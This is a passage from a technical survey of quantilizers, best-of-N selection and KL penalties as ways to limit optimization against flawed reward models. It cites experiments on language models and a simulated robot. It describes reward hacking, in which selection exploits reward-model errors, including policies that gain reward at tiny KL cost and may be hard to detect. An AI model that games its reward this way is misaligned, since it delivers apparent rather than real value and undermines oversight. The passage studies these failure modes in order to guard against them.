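| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 10 | 1.40 | 4.3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.18 | 0.909 | 5.5 | 1.70 | 4.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 0.877 | 4.1 | 1.40 | 3.1 |

Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.40 and achieves a higher average rank than the quantilizer with the same KL divergence, which averages only 0.877. It is also almost optimal by this measure, because no distribution with that KL divergence has an average rank above 0.91. However, which method looks better depends on the measure of distance, and the one that matters for rare disasters is the largest density ratio.

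A small KL divergence doesn't imply a small ratio. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under γ, and an agent raises it to 1% while leaving everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082 nats.

The agent made this event 10,000 times as likely, but a quantilizer with the same KL divergence (q = 0.92) can't make any event more than 1.09 times as likely.

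Each kind of limit bounds the average hidden cost, but each bound requires knowing something different about the cost under γ. The last column of this table shows the highest average cost a distribution can have if its density ratio, chi-squared divergence or KL divergence is no greater than that of a 0.5-quantilizer. It assumes that one action in a million under γ does a million units of harm, so the average cost under γ is 1.

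| Limit | Bound on average hidden cost | Must be finite under γ | Worst case in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio ≤ 1/q | E[c]/q | Mean | 2 |
| Chi-squared ≤ X | E[c] + √(X × variance of c) | Variance | 1,001 |
| KL ≤ K | The minimum over λ > 0 of (K + ln E[exp(λc)])/λ | Exponential moment | About 68,000 |

An exponential moment is the average of exp(λc) for some positive λ. It is finite only if the probability of a large cost falls at least exponentially with its size, as it does for a normal distribution but not for a power law. The KL bound holds because, for any given λ, the average cost times λ, minus the KL divergence, is at most ln E[exp(λc)]. The distribution that reaches this maximum has a density ratio proportional to exp(λc).

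With a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, the best policy has a density ratio proportional to exp(U/β), where U is the proxy and β is the strength of the penalty. If the proxy has a limited range, the ratio can be at most exp(range/β), which is about 22,000 for a range of 10 and β = 1. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that reproducing such a policy by rejection sampling can take a similarly large number of draws.

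### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to maximize a learned reward while a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model. They proved that a KL limit can fail badly when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. For any such reward, policies can have an arbitrarily high average reward while their KL divergence from the original model is arbitrarily close to zero.

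One such policy raises the total probability of outputs with rewards above some large t to c/t, where c is any fixed number. The average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

For example, let the reward exceed t with probability 1/t³ and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of exceeding t from one in a billion to 1%, which adds about 15 to the average reward at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the policy adds the same 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The density ratios are 10 million and 10 trillion, so any practical cap on the ratio would rule out both policies.

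If the true utility has a light tail, its average can't change much when the KL divergence is small. Nearly all of the gain in reward is then error, and the policy is no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the theorem shows that the benefit disappears but doesn't show that the policy does harm. It also shows only that such policies exist, and training might well find a different policy with a large KL divergence and high true utility.

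The forum version of this work, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, recommends capping the largest ratio, "similar to quantilizers", and predicts that this will give positive utility even with heavy-tailed errors. When the errors are independent of the true utility, better actions are at least as likely as worse ones to pass any proxy threshold, so a quantilizer's average true utility is never below that of γ.

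A reader of the forum post doubted that these policies would go unnoticed, because a trained agent would have to try some of the extreme outputs during training, where their rewards would stand out. An author agreed and changed the post to say that telling such a policy from the original by watching its actions is "difficult" rather than "impossible", but was still worried about future training methods in which people can't inspect the outliers. Another exchange covered the case where error and true utility are both heavy-tailed. A KL limit then allows almost any result, including unlimited true utility, unless something else is known about how error and utility are related.

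Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings with two open reward models, and used one of those models to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. One set of scores was ambiguous, but the others looked approximately normal. They then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

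These results suggest light tails, at least for the models tested. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Light-tailed errors wouldn't cause this if they were independent of true quality, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent.

### When designers know the mean-square error

A reward model's developers usually measure its average squared error on typical outputs. Call this ε². If P is any distribution in the ratio-bounded set and w(a) = P(a)/γ(a) is its density ratio, then

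average absolute error under P = E[w × |error|] ≤ √E[w²] × √E[error²].

Since w is at most 1/q and averages 1, E[w²] is at most 1/q. The average error under P is therefore at most ε/√q. For best-of-N, E[w²] is N²/(2N − 1), so the bound is roughly ε × √(N/2).

In this example, the proxy is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 under γ, and ε = 0.001. The guaranteed true utility is the average proxy utility minus the largest possible average error.

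| N | Guarantee for best-of-N | Guarantee for a quantilizer with q = 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.907 | 0.947 |
| 100 | 0.983 | 0.985 |
| 200 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| 10,000 | 0.929 | 0.900 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.293 | 0.000 |

The best q is ε^(2/3), here 0.01, which gives a guarantee of 1 − 1.5 × ε^(2/3), or 0.985. Best-of-N does equally well with 2/q draws, here 200. The best distribution for this kind of error has a density ratio that rises in proportion to how far a score exceeds some threshold, but here it raises the guarantee only to 0.986.

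Huang and colleagues prove general results of this kind. They measure regret, which is how much less true reward a method gets than a better policy used for comparison. If the better policy's density ratio is at most 1/q, best-of-N with somewhat more than 1/q draws has a regret of at most about ε/√q, apart from a logarithmic factor. This is the same bound as above, but it depends on choosing N well, because the regret can grow in proportion to √N × ε when N is too large.

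Best-of-N does worse if the better policy has a moderate average ratio but a very large maximum. Its regret can then be as high as about ε^(2/3) even with the best N, whereas the best possible method's regret is proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, that is 0.01 compared with 0.001 when ε = 0.001. Huang and colleagues' method, inference-time pessimism, achieves the lower regret. It uses rejection sampling to produce the rising density ratio just described. A separate penalty parameter sets how strongly it selects, so drawing more samples doesn't make the selection stronger.

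How fast harm can grow with N therefore depends on what designers know about the hidden cost under γ. If the cost's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Mroueh's inequality limits the rise in average cost to σ × √(2 × KL).

| N | Only the average, k, is known: limit on average cost | Standard deviation, σ, is known: limit on the increase | Tails are also light: limit on the increase |
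|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10k | 2.1σ | 1.7σ |
| 100 | 100k | 7.0σ | 2.7σ |
| 10,000 | 10,000k | 71σ | 4.1σ |

With light tails, going from 10 draws to 10,000 only raises the limit from 1.7σ to 4.1σ. But light tails are the hardest condition to verify, because a sample of ordinary actions is poor evidence about extreme ones.

### When does a high score mean a good result?

All these limits are worst cases. Several theorems instead describe the average true-goal value of actions whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. A quantilizer samples from these actions, so the theorems apply to it as q approaches zero.

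Kwa and colleagues consider errors that are independent of the true goal. If the errors have a much heavier tail than the goal, the goal's average value eventually returns to what it was under γ, because nearly all the highest scores come from large errors. If the errors have a very light tail and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's average value rises without limit.

Independence between the errors and the goal matters a great deal here. In one of their counterexamples, the goal has a standard normal distribution. The errors are normal and average zero at every level of the goal, but they occur only when the goal is between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre actions, so the average goal value at those scores falls back to zero.

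Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m,

average goal above the threshold ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point of proxy score adds 0.8 to the average goal. With c = 1 it adds 0.71, and with c = −1.5 it adds 1.25, because good actions then tend to have negative errors and need a higher goal value to reach the same score. The average goal always rises with the proxy score if the goal varies more than the error, but otherwise it can fall. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point lowers the average goal by 0.25.

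Even when the goal rises, its correlation with the proxy among the selected actions shrinks to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, since selection still works. Designers therefore can't conclude that selection is failing just because the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated among those actions.

In their second case, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the errors have a heavy tail and tend to be largest when the goal is low. The average goal then falls to zero as the threshold rises. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because fewer actions then pass a given threshold. When a small enough fraction q of actions passes, their average goal is about q for every tail in this family. A quantilizer that keeps one action in 10,000 would retain about a ten-thousandth of the original benefit.

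*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from results like these that developers can't know in advance where optimization will start to do harm, and so need a principled limit on it. It also suggests that proxy and goal are plausibly inversely related by default under strong optimization. The theorems support the first claim better than the second, because they show that the outcome depends on details of the joint distribution that developers rarely know, but they don't show which kind of distribution is typical.

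### Best-of-N with language models

Experiments on math and reasoning questions measure the true goal directly, since each answer is either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues tested the small model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and sampled up to 8,192 responses per question. With the weakest of their four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while their pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model for this task, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4%.

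Many of the differences across their three benchmarks weren't statistically significant. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, because they tuned its penalty but left N at 8,192. They suspect that right-or-wrong scoring hides the method's main advantage. Under such scoring, the ideal policy draws uniformly from the correct answers, so its average and largest density ratios are equal, and best-of-N should already be close to optimal.

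Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that kind of penalty too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike. They instead lower the scores of individual responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses to GSM8K questions, and used its prediction error to measure unfamiliarity. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best N and then at N = 512, for responses from a 3-billion-parameter model.

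| Benchmark | Reward model only | Familiarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Ordinary best-of-N got worse at high N on all three benchmarks, and on BigBench-Hard it lost nearly all its accuracy. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked better on every benchmark. This suggests that the reward model was unreliable on these tasks, especially outside grade-school math. The remedy might matter less with a better reward model.

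The ratio cap offers no useful protection on BigBench-Hard. At least 82% of answers were wrong at every N, so a limit of N times the base error rate already exceeds 100% at N = 2.

### Softer selection

Another remedy is soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N draws at random with probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the draw's score and β now sets how sharply the agent selects. With β = 0 it reproduces γ, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N.

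If scores lie between 0 and 1, a draw's weight is at most exp(β) and the other N − 1 draws each have a weight of at least 1. The density ratio is therefore at most

N/(1 + (N − 1) × exp(−β)).

With β = 2, the cap for soft selection is 4.5 for N = 10 and 7.3 for N = 1,000, and it never exceeds exp(2) ≈ 7.4 however many draws the agent takes. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) proves that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the same expression. It also finds that softening helps most when the reward model is poor.

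Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, produce the same kind of selection by adding random noise to the scores, which also hides information about the people whose judgments trained the reward model. They assume normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. As N grows, the average error of the selected response increases without limit under ordinary best-of-N, but with noise of scale σ it levels off at s²/σ. More noise reduces this error but also discards useful information in the scores. In one typical setting, the guarantee for large N applies only after more than 10,000 draws.

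### Best-of-N in robot control

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether selection can make a simulated robot less safe. The robot had to handle objects without touching obstacles or human hands. A trained policy proposed between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements, and a verifier program simulated each one and scored it for safety and progress. The robot followed the highest-scoring sequence for five control steps, then repeated the process. The researchers ran each of 60 tasks ten times in each condition.

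Khattar and colleagues deliberately put errors into the verifier by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. This let them score the same choices with an accurate simulation.

| Condition | Safe completion | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| N = 75, faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
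| N = 75, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, selection with a faulty verifier still helped slightly, but in some groups of tasks it made results worse. In the hardest tasks involving human safety, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulation, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a task of handing over a soda, safe completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect strongly, and each soda figure comes from only ten runs.

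More candidates also led to more unsafe choices that the verifier had marked as safe. To isolate this effect, the researchers took saved decisions with noisy position estimates and applied a rule that considered only candidates marked safe. The number of decisions with an undetected violation rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. No filter based on the verifier's predictions could have removed these violations.

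The density-ratio argument limits this increase. The best of 75 random candidates is among the first five with probability 1/15, in which case it is also the best of those five. Using 75 candidates can therefore make undetected violations at most 15 times as common as using five, and the actual increase was a factor of 1.7. But this limit applies to one decision from a given starting point. A run could include up to 40 decisions, so the limit for a whole run at N = 75 is 75^40, which is too large to rule anything out.

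Soft selection improved both measures at N = 75 for each type of error, although the best β differed:

| Verifier error | Best-of-75: safe completion, violations | Soft selection: safe completion, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 runs, so the safe completion rates are uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. Given that uncertainty, the gains are modest, and the one for noisy positions could easily be due to chance.

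Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the relative weights of safety and progress in the score. They followed *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026), which fits the weights of several scores to a small set of examples with known true rewards. A misleading score can get a negative weight. For the hardest human-safety tasks, the new weights combined with soft selection reversed the decline, and safe completion rose from 80% at N = 30 to 86% at N = 75. Across the 57 tasks held out from the fitting, the new weights made little difference when the simulated arm responded too strongly and made both measures worse when it responded too weakly.
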